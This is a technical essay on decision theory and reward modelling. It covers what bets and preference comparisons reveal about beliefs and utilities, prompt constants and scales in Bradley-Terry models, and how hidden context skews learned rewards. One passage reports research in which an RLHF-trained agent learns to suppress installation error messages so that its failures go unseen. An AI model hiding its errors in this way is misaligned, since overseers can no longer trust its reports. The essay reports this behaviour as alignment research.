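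A Bayesian's probability before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after it. Assuming equal value, the nurse's probability would drop from 67% to 56% on average, which is impossible for a Bayesian who knows how often each result occurs. In this example, only a ratio of two to one makes the figures agree. An analyst who knew the test's accuracy wouldn't need the bets before the test. Good results occur half the time, so 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, which again gives p = ½.

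This method requires many independent decisions. Tsakas points out that nobody can collect them for a one-off event, such as one man's recovery or the next presidential election. They are easier to find in the applications Lu proposes, such as hiring, loan approvals and medical advice. The calculation for the nurse also uses the actual frequency of good results, so the analyst would recover the wrong belief if the nurse expected a different frequency.

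### Choosing a menu, then choosing from it

Sometimes the uncertain state is the chooser's own future taste. Someone who does not know whether they will want steak or salad tonight has a reason to book a restaurant that serves both. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine the choice of a menu with the later choice from it. The value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ μ(s) · (the highest utility available from A in state s),

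where each state s is a possible taste and μ(s) is its probability.

Consider a diner who is indifferent between a restaurant that serves only steak and one that serves only salad. The diner might expect to want each dish equally often and care equally about getting the right one, or might expect to want steak on four nights out of five but care four times as much on the salad nights. Restaurant choices alone can't distinguish these cases. Choices at the table reveal how often the diner wants each dish, but not how much getting it matters. If the diner orders steak on 80% of visits to a restaurant that serves both, we can combine this with the indifference between restaurants to infer that getting the right dish matters four times as much on a salad night as on a steak night.

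Ahn and Sarver's theorem assumes a finite number of tastes and menus of lotteries, and each stage of choice must fit its own standard model. A larger menu can never be worse, which excludes a dieter who avoids restaurants with cake. Two axioms then connect the stages:

- If adding an option to a menu makes the menu strictly better, the person must sometimes choose that option.
- If the person sometimes chooses an added option, and would still do so after any small enough change to the option or the rest of the menu, then adding it must make the menu strictly better. The proviso excludes options that the person picks only to break a tie.

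The proof takes the probabilities from the later choices and rescales the utilities from the menu choices to match. The probabilities are then unique, and the utilities are unique up to a common unit and a separate additive constant for each taste. An observer can therefore compare how much dinner matters on the two kinds of night, but cannot tell which kind the diner enjoys more. If only the first axiom holds, the person may have overlooked some future tastes. An observer can still infer from later choices how likely those tastes are, but not how much they matter.

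The two axioms require a person to foresee the right tastes, but not to assign them the right probabilities. A diner who wrongly expected an even split, and cared equally about both dishes, would also be indifferent between the two specialist restaurants and would also order steak 80% of the time. Ahn and Sarver assume that beliefs match observed frequencies. They describe this as a normalisation, and argue that it is more compelling than state-independence because it rests on something observable. That seems right, but the assumption gives the diner's belief only if the diner forecasts well. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, takes another approach to identifying beliefs about future tastes, by letting people's choices of menu depend on observable states.

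### People with more than one estimate

All these methods add something to the original bets. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that bets alone can be enough if the person does not maximise expected utility. Suppose the husband thinks his wife's chance of survival is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and judges each bet by whichever probability in that range makes it look worst. Suppose also that he is offered packages that pay one sum if she lives and another if she dies.

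If the payment for survival is less than half the payment for death, he is worse off when she lives, counting only the payments, and uses the 60% estimate. One more dollar if she lives is then worth 0.6 to him, against 0.4 × ½ = 0.2 for one more dollar if she dies, a ratio of 3. If the payment for survival is more than half the payment for death, he uses the 40% estimate, and the ratio falls to 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. The ratio jumps where the two payments are worth the same to him, so the observer learns that $50 if she lives is worth as much to him as $100 if she dies. Dividing both ratios by this factor of 2 gives odds of 1.5 and 0.67, which correspond to his estimates of 60% and 40%. For the original downhearted husband, who has one estimate, the ratio is 2 everywhere, with no jump.

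Mononen's general condition is that uncertainty is "full-dimensional", meaning that the person's estimates vary in every direction that probabilities can. The condition can also be stated in terms of choices. Two acts are unambiguously indifferent if the person remains indifferent between them after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third act. The condition requires any two such acts to be equally good in every state that matters to the person. Mononen proves that, for a broad family of models of choice under uncertainty, this condition holds exactly when choices identify the person's range of probabilities and the relative sizes of their utility differences across states. In a narrower family that includes worst-case reasoning, choices also identify utility levels.

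Anyone who maximises expected utility violates the condition. The original downhearted husband is indifferent between a bet that pays $50 if she lives and one that pays $100 if she dies, and no mixing changes that, yet the two bets differ in both states. Identification also fails across any event if all the estimates agree on its probability.

Mononen also disputes some of the moral hazard results described earlier. Mononen argues that Drèze's identification theorems are incorrect because they do not require the smallest set of probabilities that fits the choices, and that a related result by Baccelli fails because probabilities that vary with the act are not unique. The claim that influence over events reveals beliefs is therefore less certain than the simple algebra suggests.

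### Whether choice can ever be enough

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli claims that if a person cannot influence the events in question, any complete solution must use preferences that choices cannot reveal. One argument concerns husbands like the downhearted one, whose bets fit rival descriptions of their beliefs and utilities equally well. Even saying that such a husband's utility is state-independent amounts to saying that he is indifferent between, for example, "$100 and she lives" and "$100 and she dies", and no choice could reveal that preference.

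Baccelli's other argument concerns people whose tastes visibly change with the state, such as someone for whom $x is worth x in one event, −x in a second, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth. Existing extensions of Savage's theorem rely on comparing bets across events, and these four utility functions have too little in common for the comparisons to work.

Tsakas's proxy can handle this second case. It does not compare money in one event with money in another, and choices within each event show whether the person wants more money or less. It also works for the downhearted husband. It uses only choices between bets that someone could offer and pay out, so the claim that *preferences* must extend beyond choice looks too strong. But the observer must assume that the person has no stake in the proxy, and Tsakas acknowledges that choices cannot confirm this, just as they cannot confirm state-independence.

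Lu's method and Ahn and Sarver's also use only choices and rely on assumptions that choices cannot fully test. Lu assumes that news does not change tastes, while Ahn and Sarver assume that people correctly anticipate how often their tastes will change. *Expected Utility in 3D* identifies a further assumption behind the standard theory, that the probabilities are the same for every act. Choices that fit the theory also fit descriptions in which the probabilities vary between acts.

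Mononen's result is the clearest exception. Baccelli developed the original argument for people with a single probability estimate and said that this involved no loss of generality, but later dropped that view. Within the family of models that Mononen considers, the original claim is therefore false for people with a full range of estimates. A weaker claim still holds for people who maximise expected utility. Separating their beliefs from their utilities requires either preferences that no choice can reveal or an assumption that no choice can verify.

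Baccelli asked for a *complete* solution, though, and none of these methods recovers the devastated husband's belief. Tsakas's bets would have to pay the husband after his wife's death, when he would not care about the money. Ahn and Sarver exclude states in which the person is indifferent to everything, and Mononen's theorem does not recover utilities in states that never affect choice. Karni and Schmeidler's questions establish that the husband would not care about money if his wife died, but they do not determine how probable he thinks her death is.

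## What comparisons identify within and across prompts

Like Mr Smith choosing between bets, labelers often choose between responses without knowing the facts that determine how good each one is, so the result about products of probability and utility also applies to preference labels. Reward-model data are also more limited than Savage's bets, because no comparison spans two prompts.

### Responses as acts

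Suppose a user asks when a small company was founded. One response gives a specific year, and the other says the date is uncertain and suggests where to look. The labeler cannot check the year. Each response is then an act in Savage's sense, because its consequence depends on whether the year is right.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let the specific answer be worth 10 if it is right and −L if it is wrong, and let the hedge be worth 0 either way. To a labeler who gives the answer a probability p of being right, it is worth

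10p − L(1 − p).

If the labels split evenly between the two responses, this value must be 0. At least two quite different descriptions of the labelers fit:

| | Confident, and errors are costly | Unsure, and errors are mild |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is right | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | 90 | 10 |
| Value of the answer to the labelers | 9 − 9 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Value if such answers are right 70% of the time | 7 − 27 = −20 | 7 − 3 = +4 |

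Now the developer checks a sample and finds that answers like this one are right 70% of the time. If the labelers were confident and errors are serious, the hedge is better by 20 points. If they were unsure and errors are minor, the specific answer is better by 4 points. The developer therefore doesn't know which way to correct the scores for the labelers' mistaken beliefs. Collecting more labels of the same kind or comparing more responses to the same prompt would not help because, as in the picnic example, changing the utilities of every possible response can offset a change in the probabilities.

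If the developer also knew that the labelers' probability was 0.9, the even split would give L = 90. But knowing the labelers' beliefs is not always enough. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies labelers who see only part of what an AI agent did, form a belief about the rest, and prefer whichever run has the higher expected value under that belief. In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. If a labeler who sees no message about an installation thinks it unlikely that the agent tried, failed and hid the errors, standard RLHF teaches the agent to hide them.

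In the same example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The labels can determine only the average value of these two cases, weighted by the labeler's belief. Suppose the labeler thinks them equally likely and the average is 5. The values could be 5 and 5, or 100 for the installation with suppressed errors and −90 for the one without. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited labels and known beliefs determine the values only up to a constant, plus any possible change in values that averages to zero under every belief the labeler forms.

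They also ran four small simulations. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that used the labeler's true beliefs found it in three cases, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because the theory left the values undetermined in that case.

Nobody could write down an evaluator's probability for every hidden history of a real computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. (In a well-known early experiment, evaluators watching a video approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball.) They model feedback as the sum, over features, of how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present times how much they value it. The values are identified if the evaluator's beliefs vary in enough directions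 to cover every combination of features that can occur. For example, if evaluators take every confident answer to be correct and every hesitant one to be wrong, their feedback determines only the combined value of confidence and correctness, not the value of a confident answer that is wrong. Applying the theory requires knowing the whole belief model, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that no one has a list of the features people use.

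### The prompt constant

For the rest of this section, let u(x, y) be the value the labeler assigns to response y to prompt x, with beliefs and utilities combined. Pairwise comparisons only partly identify even this combined value.

Take two score functions, r₁ and r₂, that predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of responses to a prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal probabilities mean equal score differences:

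r₁(x, y) − r₁(x, y′) = r₂(x, y) − r₂(x, y′).

Moving terms across gives

r₂(x, y) − r₁(x, y) = r₂(x, y′) − r₁(x, y′).

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on y′, so the difference between the two functions must be the same for every response to x. This difference is the prompt constant c(x). If Bradley-Terry holds and every pair has been compared, c(x) is the only thing left undetermined within a prompt.

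Ranking more responses, say nine instead of two, does not identify the constant c(x) either. In the standard model of rankings, the labeler picks the best response, then the next best from those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the response's score. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding c(x) to every score multiplies all these exponentials by the same number, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

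The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the general form of the model leaves one constant undetermined for a whole set of competitors, such as the teams in a sports league. This does no harm within a league because only the gaps between the teams' scores matter. Reward-model data are like thousands of leagues whose teams never play teams from other leagues, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. A prompt can also have more than one. If labelers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, that prompt has two undetermined constants.

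The same cancellation affects what a reward model can learn about features of the text. Liu and colleagues point out that in a linear reward model, comparisons identify only the weights that affect differences between responses. A weight on "the prompt is about cooking" adds the same amount to both responses' rewards, so it cancels. Comparisons can still identify a prompt's effect when the prompt changes how much a feature of the response matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a short story.

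Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also set out when score differences reflect how people in general would judge a pair, as developers want. Who labels a pair must be unrelated to its contents, and every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing in the data. Both conditions often fail. Medical experts, for instance, may ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers, so a model trained on users' own prompts could learn the experts' taste as if it were general. No dataset covers every possible text either, so the model has to rely on features that texts share.

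Comparisons can identify a score difference that doesn't reflect anyone's values. Pukdee and colleagues consider datasets in which the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources. The Bradley-Terry score of a response then converges, up to a constant, to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. If a developer always labeled a large model's response as better than a small model's, the scores would measure how much more a response resembles the large model's writing than the small model's.

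### The prompt scale

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for how noisy the judgments are. Adding one gives

log-odds of choosing y over y′ = λ(x) · [u(x, y) − u(x, y′)],

where λ(x) is the prompt scale. It is small when people judge responses to that prompt inconsistently. If every value difference on a prompt doubles and λ(x) halves, each log-odds stays the same, so the comparisons identify only the product.

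Here is an illustration with two prompts on which the labels look identical:

| Prompt | Share choosing the better response | Log-odds | Prompt scale | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unclear medical question | 73% | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| A request for a birthday joke | 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The medical responses may differ four times as much in value, but the question is so unclear that labelers often pick the worse one. Or both gaps may be 1, with labelers equally reliable on both prompts. A standard reward model gives both pairs a score gap of 1, which amounts to assuming that λ(x) is the same for every prompt.

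Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same formula from the noisy judge described earlier by letting the size of the judge's errors depend on the prompt. They estimate a relative scale for each prompt but do not claim that it measures labeling noise, since it could also reflect a difficult task, unclear instructions or errors in the models they use to estimate it. Most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses, which is very little data for estimating a prompt's scale. The formula is also a simplification, because attention can vary between pairs within a prompt, and pooling labels from people in different unrecorded circumstances can also bring a majority closer to an even split.

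A common approach is to fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this for a person who weighs several qualities of a response. Suppose the person's choices fit weights of 3 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, with a noise level of 1. Weights of 6 and 2 with a noise level of 2 would fit equally well. If the weights must add up to 1, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the noise level is 0.25. These weights measure how much the person cares about accuracy *relative to* brevity, but only if the responses vary enough to separate the two qualities. They cannot show whether one person cares more than another about both, because everyone's weights are made to add up to 1.

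van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, likewise set the noise level to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. Other researchers add data that can fix the scale, such as known margins between responses or, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), judgments of each response against two fixed quality thresholds.

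### How prompts differ from Savage's states

Prompts resemble Savage's states in that the value of a response depends on the prompt, but each of Savage's acts has a consequence in every state, while a response answers only one prompt. When Ana packs soup, she accepts a worse lunch on a warm day for a better one on a cold day, and enough choices like this reveal that the cold-day difference counts for twice as much as the warm-day one. A labeler who picks the better of two apologies doesn't accept a worse bread recipe in exchange, so the choice doesn't reveal how much the difference between the apologies counts relative to a difference between recipes.

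A whole language model is the closest thing to one of Savage's acts, because it has a response to every prompt. Suppose one model writes better apologies and another writes better recipes, and a user needs both equally often. If the user picks the first model, the difference between the apologies must matter more to them than the difference between the recipes. Standard reward-model training does not use choices between whole models.

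Only the assumption about noise links the prompts. If labelers are equally noisy everywhere, then a 95% majority on one prompt and a 73% majority on another mean that the first value gap is three times as large. Without that assumption, the majorities tell us nothing about which gap is larger. Reward-model data are weaker than Savage's in this respect. (Unknown facts *within* a prompt are more like Savage's states. Both the specific year and the hedge have consequences whether or not the year is right.)

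A trained network gives definite scores to responses on different prompts because it uses the same parameters for all of them. *ResponseRank* observes that standard RLHF relies entirely on this generalisation to learn preference strength. The network may generalise well, for example if a prompt has close neighbours with many labels. But another network could fit every comparison equally well and differ on which of two prompts has the larger gap.

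### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Whether any of this matters depends on what the developer does with the scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from it. Training could end with any reward function that produces the same data as the true one. The use therefore tolerates the ambiguity if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

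f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The two earlier score functions for apologies and recipes predict the same labels but differ by 10 points on both recipes. If the developer wants the better response to each prompt, both functions select apology A and recipe C, so the difference doesn't affect this use. If the developer wants every response that scores above 5, the first function selects nothing and the second selects both recipes, including the worse one.

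As we saw, training a language model with a penalty for moving away from the reference model tolerates the prompt constant. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the term for every response to the prompt by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The prompt scale does not disappear. If the learned score is λ(x) · u(x, y), the trained model satisfies

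π(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x) · exp(λ(x) · u(x, y)/β),

so a prompt with λ(x) = 0.25 is in effect trained with a penalty four times as strong. With β = 1, the learned scores multiply the better response's relative probability by about 2.7 on both the medical question and the joke. If the value gaps really are 4 and 1, the values themselves would call for factors of about 55 and 2.7. The training still favours the better response on both prompts, but it does much less than it should on the one where more is at stake.

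Some training methods discard the scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. With two responses, scores of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0 and 4. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the resulting objective does not depend on the absolute values of the rewards. Errors in the prompt scale therefore don't affect GRPO, but even if the developer knew that the medical gap was four times as large, the method would not use that information.

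Average scores can rank two language models in the wrong order even when both answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel but the prompt scales do not. Suppose the first model's response is better by 4 on the medical question and worse by 2 on the joke, making it better by 1 on average. With prompt scales of 0.25 and 1, the score differences are +1 and −2, so the first model appears to be worse by half a point on average.

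Uses that compare a score with a fixed number, or with scores on other prompts, depend on both the constant and the scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that using it to route queries or block unsafe responses requires a further calibration step. *Poolwise* (2026) examines whether tests of a reward model within prompts predict how well it selects the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts. In principle they need not, since a model could rank every pair within each prompt correctly and still have arbitrary constants across prompts.

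| Use of the scores | Prompt constant | Prompt scale |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model | No effect | Changes how far the model moves |
| Training with GRPO's normalised scores | No effect | No effect |
| Comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts | No effect | Can reverse the result |
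| Applying one threshold to all prompts | Can change what passes | Can change what passes |
| Selecting responses from a pool of prompts | Can change the selection | Can change the selection |

Trained reward models behave differently from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The relation between a response's score and its rank varied with the prompt. The variation could come from arbitrary constants and scales, but responses to some prompts may also differ more in quality.

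*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this variation in its theory. It treats a reward model's score as a slope times the true value, plus an offset and an error. The slope and offset are separate for each prompt, and thresholds are also set for each prompt. One prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a public reward model, gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who both won titles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not. A threshold of zero would reject all three. A better threshold would not fully solve the problem, because Sock outscores Farah, and an offset and a positive slope cannot reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt.

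A developer can remove the constants by choosing a reference response and giving it a score of zero on every prompt. Economists often do this with an "outside option", such as buying nothing, and van der Laan and colleagues extend the idea by setting the average score under a reference policy to zero. If the developer used refusals or the reference model's average response, the scores would measure improvement over a refusal or over a typical response. To read the scores as absolute values, though, the developer would have to assume that a refusal is worth the same on every prompt, when it is surely worth more in reply to a request for help with a crime than in reply to a request for a recipe.

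### When a response changes what comes next

The prompt constant is harmless in ordinary training because the model does not choose its prompts, but in a conversation the model's responses partly determine which prompts come next. Suppose a user makes a vague request. Response A answers at once and ends the conversation. Response B asks what the user meant, which leads to a second prompt with possible responses C and D. Labelers judge each turn separately, and the scores are 1 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. Answering at once earns a total of 1, and so does asking and then giving response C.

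Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves the probability of every label unchanged, but it raises the total for asking first to 11. A model trained to maximise the total would then ask for clarification whether or not it was needed. Subtracting 10 from B's score would restore the balance, but it would also change the difference between A's and B's scores, which is fixed by the comparison between them. The developer needs comparisons of whole conversations, or some other way to fix the second prompt's constant.

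There is a kind of change that does balance out. Give each state of the conversation a number Φ, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This is called potential shaping. What the agent gains on entering a state, it pays back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, everything cancels except the number for the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

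Skalse and colleagues work out what different kinds of data leave undetermined in this setting. In their noisy comparisons, people choose between trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to total discounted reward. In their noiseless comparisons, people always choose the trajectory with the higher total.

| What people compare | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
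| Fragments of trajectories, with noise | Only rewards for steps that can never happen |
| Complete trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Fragments, without noise | At least the unit of reward and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
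| Complete trajectories, without noise | At least everything listed for noisy complete trajectories, plus the unit |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories | Exactly what noisy complete trajectories leave, plus the unit |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the error rate carries information about the size of the gap between two options, while a labeler who never errs produces a 100% majority however small the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes. The noise level must also be known to recover the unit.

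The result for noisy fragments is the most favourable in the table, but language-model data do not meet its conditions. It assumes that people can compare any two fragments, including a single step with an empty fragment. Because the empty fragment is worth zero, that comparison fixes the constants. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt and never compare a response with an empty fragment. Even the result for complete trajectories assumes comparisons between different starting points. If labelers only compare conversations with the same opening prompt, each opening prompt has its own undetermined constant.

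In a fixed environment, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study leave some ambiguity about the reward, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance. Suppose a risky action turns out well 80% of the time and disastrously otherwise, while a safe action is always mediocre. If the good outcome is worth 10, the disastrous one 0 and the mediocre one 5, the risky action is better, with an expected value of 8. If the mediocre outcome is worth 9 instead, the safe action is better, but noiseless comparisons of the outcomes would be the same because their order hasn't changed.

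Comparing policies does not always require identifying the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues consider a person who plans ahead but makes random errors of a known form. Using the log probability of each of this person's actions as its reward gives the correct difference in long-run value between any two policies, in units of the noise, but not the absolute value of either. With a single decision and a 73% majority, the difference is log 0.73 − log 0.27, or about 1, as in Bradley-Terry.

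These guarantees can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the data determine only an action's average reward over what might happen next. A response might satisfy half of users and leave the other half with a follow-up question, for an average reward of 5. Satisfaction and a follow-up question could be worth 10 and 0, or 4 and 6. If 90% of a new group of users are satisfied, the average becomes 9 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. The theorem covers expert demonstrations, among other sources. It does not apply to comparisons of fully observed trajectories, which include the outcome that occurred, but a labeler who judges a response before the user has replied can only judge the average.

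If each of two kinds of data determines something the other doesn't, combining them leaves less undetermined than using either alone.

All of these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the second assumption for learning from demonstrations and work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. They argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be fully correct. Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not easily solve this problem. They cite impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a learner that infers the reward and the behavioural model together, and prefers simple explanations, always has degenerate solutions available.

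## Averaging over hidden context

Suppose 60% of the people who ask how to get rid of a mole mean one in their lawn, and a gardening answer is worth 2 points more to them than advice to see a dermatologist. The other 40% mean one on their skin, and to them the dermatologist answer is worth 4 points more. Each user picks one of the two answers, and the dataset contains their choices but not which kind of mole they meant.

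On average the dermatologist answer is better, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. But under the Bradley-Terry model, users with a lawn mole choose the gardening answer 88.1% of the time and users with a skin mole choose it 1.8% of the time, so its overall share is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536.

A reward model that fits this 53.6% majority scores the gardening answer 0.14 points higher.

In general, let w(s) be the share of labels that come from state s. A state here can be a user's purpose, an annotator's condition or a type of person. If r_s gives the scores that apply in state s, the reward model has to fit

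P(y preferred to y′ given x) = Σ w(s) · σ(r_s(x, y) − r_s(x, y′)).

If σ were a straight line, this would equal σ of the average gap, and the reward model would learn average values. But σ flattens out at both ends, so making a strong preference even stronger barely changes how often an answer is chosen. If the dermatologist answer were worth 40 points more to users with a skin mole, instead of 4, the average gap would go from −0.4 to −14.8, but the gardening answer's share would fall only from 53.6% to 52.8%.

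The majority preference also depends on who does the labeling. An outside labeler who doesn't know which mole the user means, but knows the right probabilities and wants what is best for users, averages the values before choosing. For this labeler the gap is −0.4, and they pick the dermatologist answer 60% of the time. Users know which mole they mean, so pooling their labels averages their choices instead. Two datasets can therefore have opposite majorities even when the answers and the users' needs are the same.

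Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out who loses influence when scores are weighted sums of features and the feature differences between responses are normally distributed. The fitted feature weights are then proportional to an average of individual people's feature weights, in which each person counts according to the variance of their choices. Someone who splits evenly between two responses has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks one of them 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.05. How much a person counts in the average shrinks only about as fast as their preference grows, so their influence levels off. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that training ignores the people with the strongest preferences altogether.

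### What the fitted scores rank

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the general case, where the hidden context can be anything from the labeler's identity to the day of the week or a random mistake. They prove that a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that people choose a response over the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and scores that can take any values.

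The proof rests on a property of the best fit. For each response, the model's predicted wins must match its actual wins, because otherwise raising or lowering that response's score would improve the fit. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the responses with more actual wins must have the higher scores. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best fit exists, which doesn't change the order.)

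In one of their examples, labelers always choose the response they value more, but the values depend on a hidden state:

| Response | Value in 60% of cases | Value in 30% of cases | Value in 10% of cases | Average value | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Response A has the highest average value and wins a majority against each of the others, but B gets the highest score because it beats C so often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. It also notes that the theorem holds only approximately in real training, because real training uses sparse comparisons and one network for all prompts.

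*Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a talk on the same work, describes a simulation in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number. Options above 0.8 are worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, so on average they are also worth their own number. The trained network's scores peaked just below 0.8. A developer might conclude that people dislike gambles, but every simulated labeler chose whichever option was worth more at the time. To address this, the researchers propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response.

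The ranking also depends on how often each response appears in comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. It also gets the highest score if the third makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but at 4% the first response overtakes it. No amount of extra data would correct this. Using reward estimates for political groups in Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions.

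Pooled labels need not fit any set of scores exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that they fit only if each response can be assigned a positive number h such that, for every pair, the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of the two h's. A single pair always meets this condition, so we cannot tell from the 53.6% majority on the mole question that two kinds of user produced it. With three or more responses, the shares can violate the condition, which shows that the model is wrong but does not identify the reason.

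### When the scores agree with average values

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the scores rank responses by average value if hidden context makes each response's value depart from its average independently of the others and with the same distribution. The proof has a technical condition too, that small differences between these departures can occur. Random slips of judgment may meet these requirements, but differences in what people need usually won't, because they make some responses far more divisive than others.

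Aouad and colleagues instead assume that people's departures from the average are symmetric, which allows some responses to be more divisive than others. Under this condition, the majority on each pair favours the response with the higher average value. Standard training can still get the order wrong, so they replace its loss function with one that counts only whether the scores agree with each label. In simulations with artificial personas, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The mole users don't meet the condition, because 60% of them are 2.4 points above the average gap and 40% are 3.6 points below it.

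Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them but could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. Training on the pooled labels teaches the assistant to leave it out, because the labels record which answer each user prefers but not how strongly. But the researchers don't claim that average value is always a better guide than the pooled labels. A system that gave full weight to the strength of preferences would cater to whoever held the most extreme ones, which could be dangerous.

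Borda counts also give labelers a reason to lie. Suppose three labelers rank A over B over C, and two rank B over A over C. If all five are honest, A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. If the two who favour B falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's share drops to 60% and B gets the highest score. A lone labeler who sees a few random pairs could hardly do this, but a coordinated group might.

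### Why anonymous labels cannot reveal the average

A better way of fitting the labels would not solve the problem in general. A 53.6% majority for the gardening answer could also come from users who all prefer it by 0.14 points. The average favours the dermatologist answer in the first population and the gardening answer in the second, but the two datasets look the same if each user labels one pair anonymously. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a similar pair of populations, in which users make no errors.

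Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger result for any continuous model of noisy choice. Without information about who gave which label, no method is guaranteed to recover the ranking by average reward more reliably than guessing, however many labels are requested in advance. One of their proofs uses populations in which most people are indifferent. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 1 point, so that 73% of labels favour A. If instead one person in 100 prefers A by 100 points and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but A's share falls to 50.5%. With one person in 10,000 and a gap of 10,000 points, it is 50.005%. In populations that favour B on average, A's share can be just as close to 50% from below, so any fixed number of labels is too few for some populations.

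The dilution argument needs preferences of unlimited strength. If their strength is limited, there is also a limit on how badly a well-chosen method can do, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates it. Suppose the strongest possible preference gives log-odds of 5, so that the person chooses their favourite 99.3% of the time. If each user provides one comparison, every method has some population for which it achieves no more than about 40% of the best possible average utility. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. When training also limits how far the model can move from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case loss grows exponentially with the strength of preferences. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a policy no permitted rival would beat in a majority of comparisons, comes close to the best possible guarantee. These are worst cases, and an ordinary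 population might lose much less.

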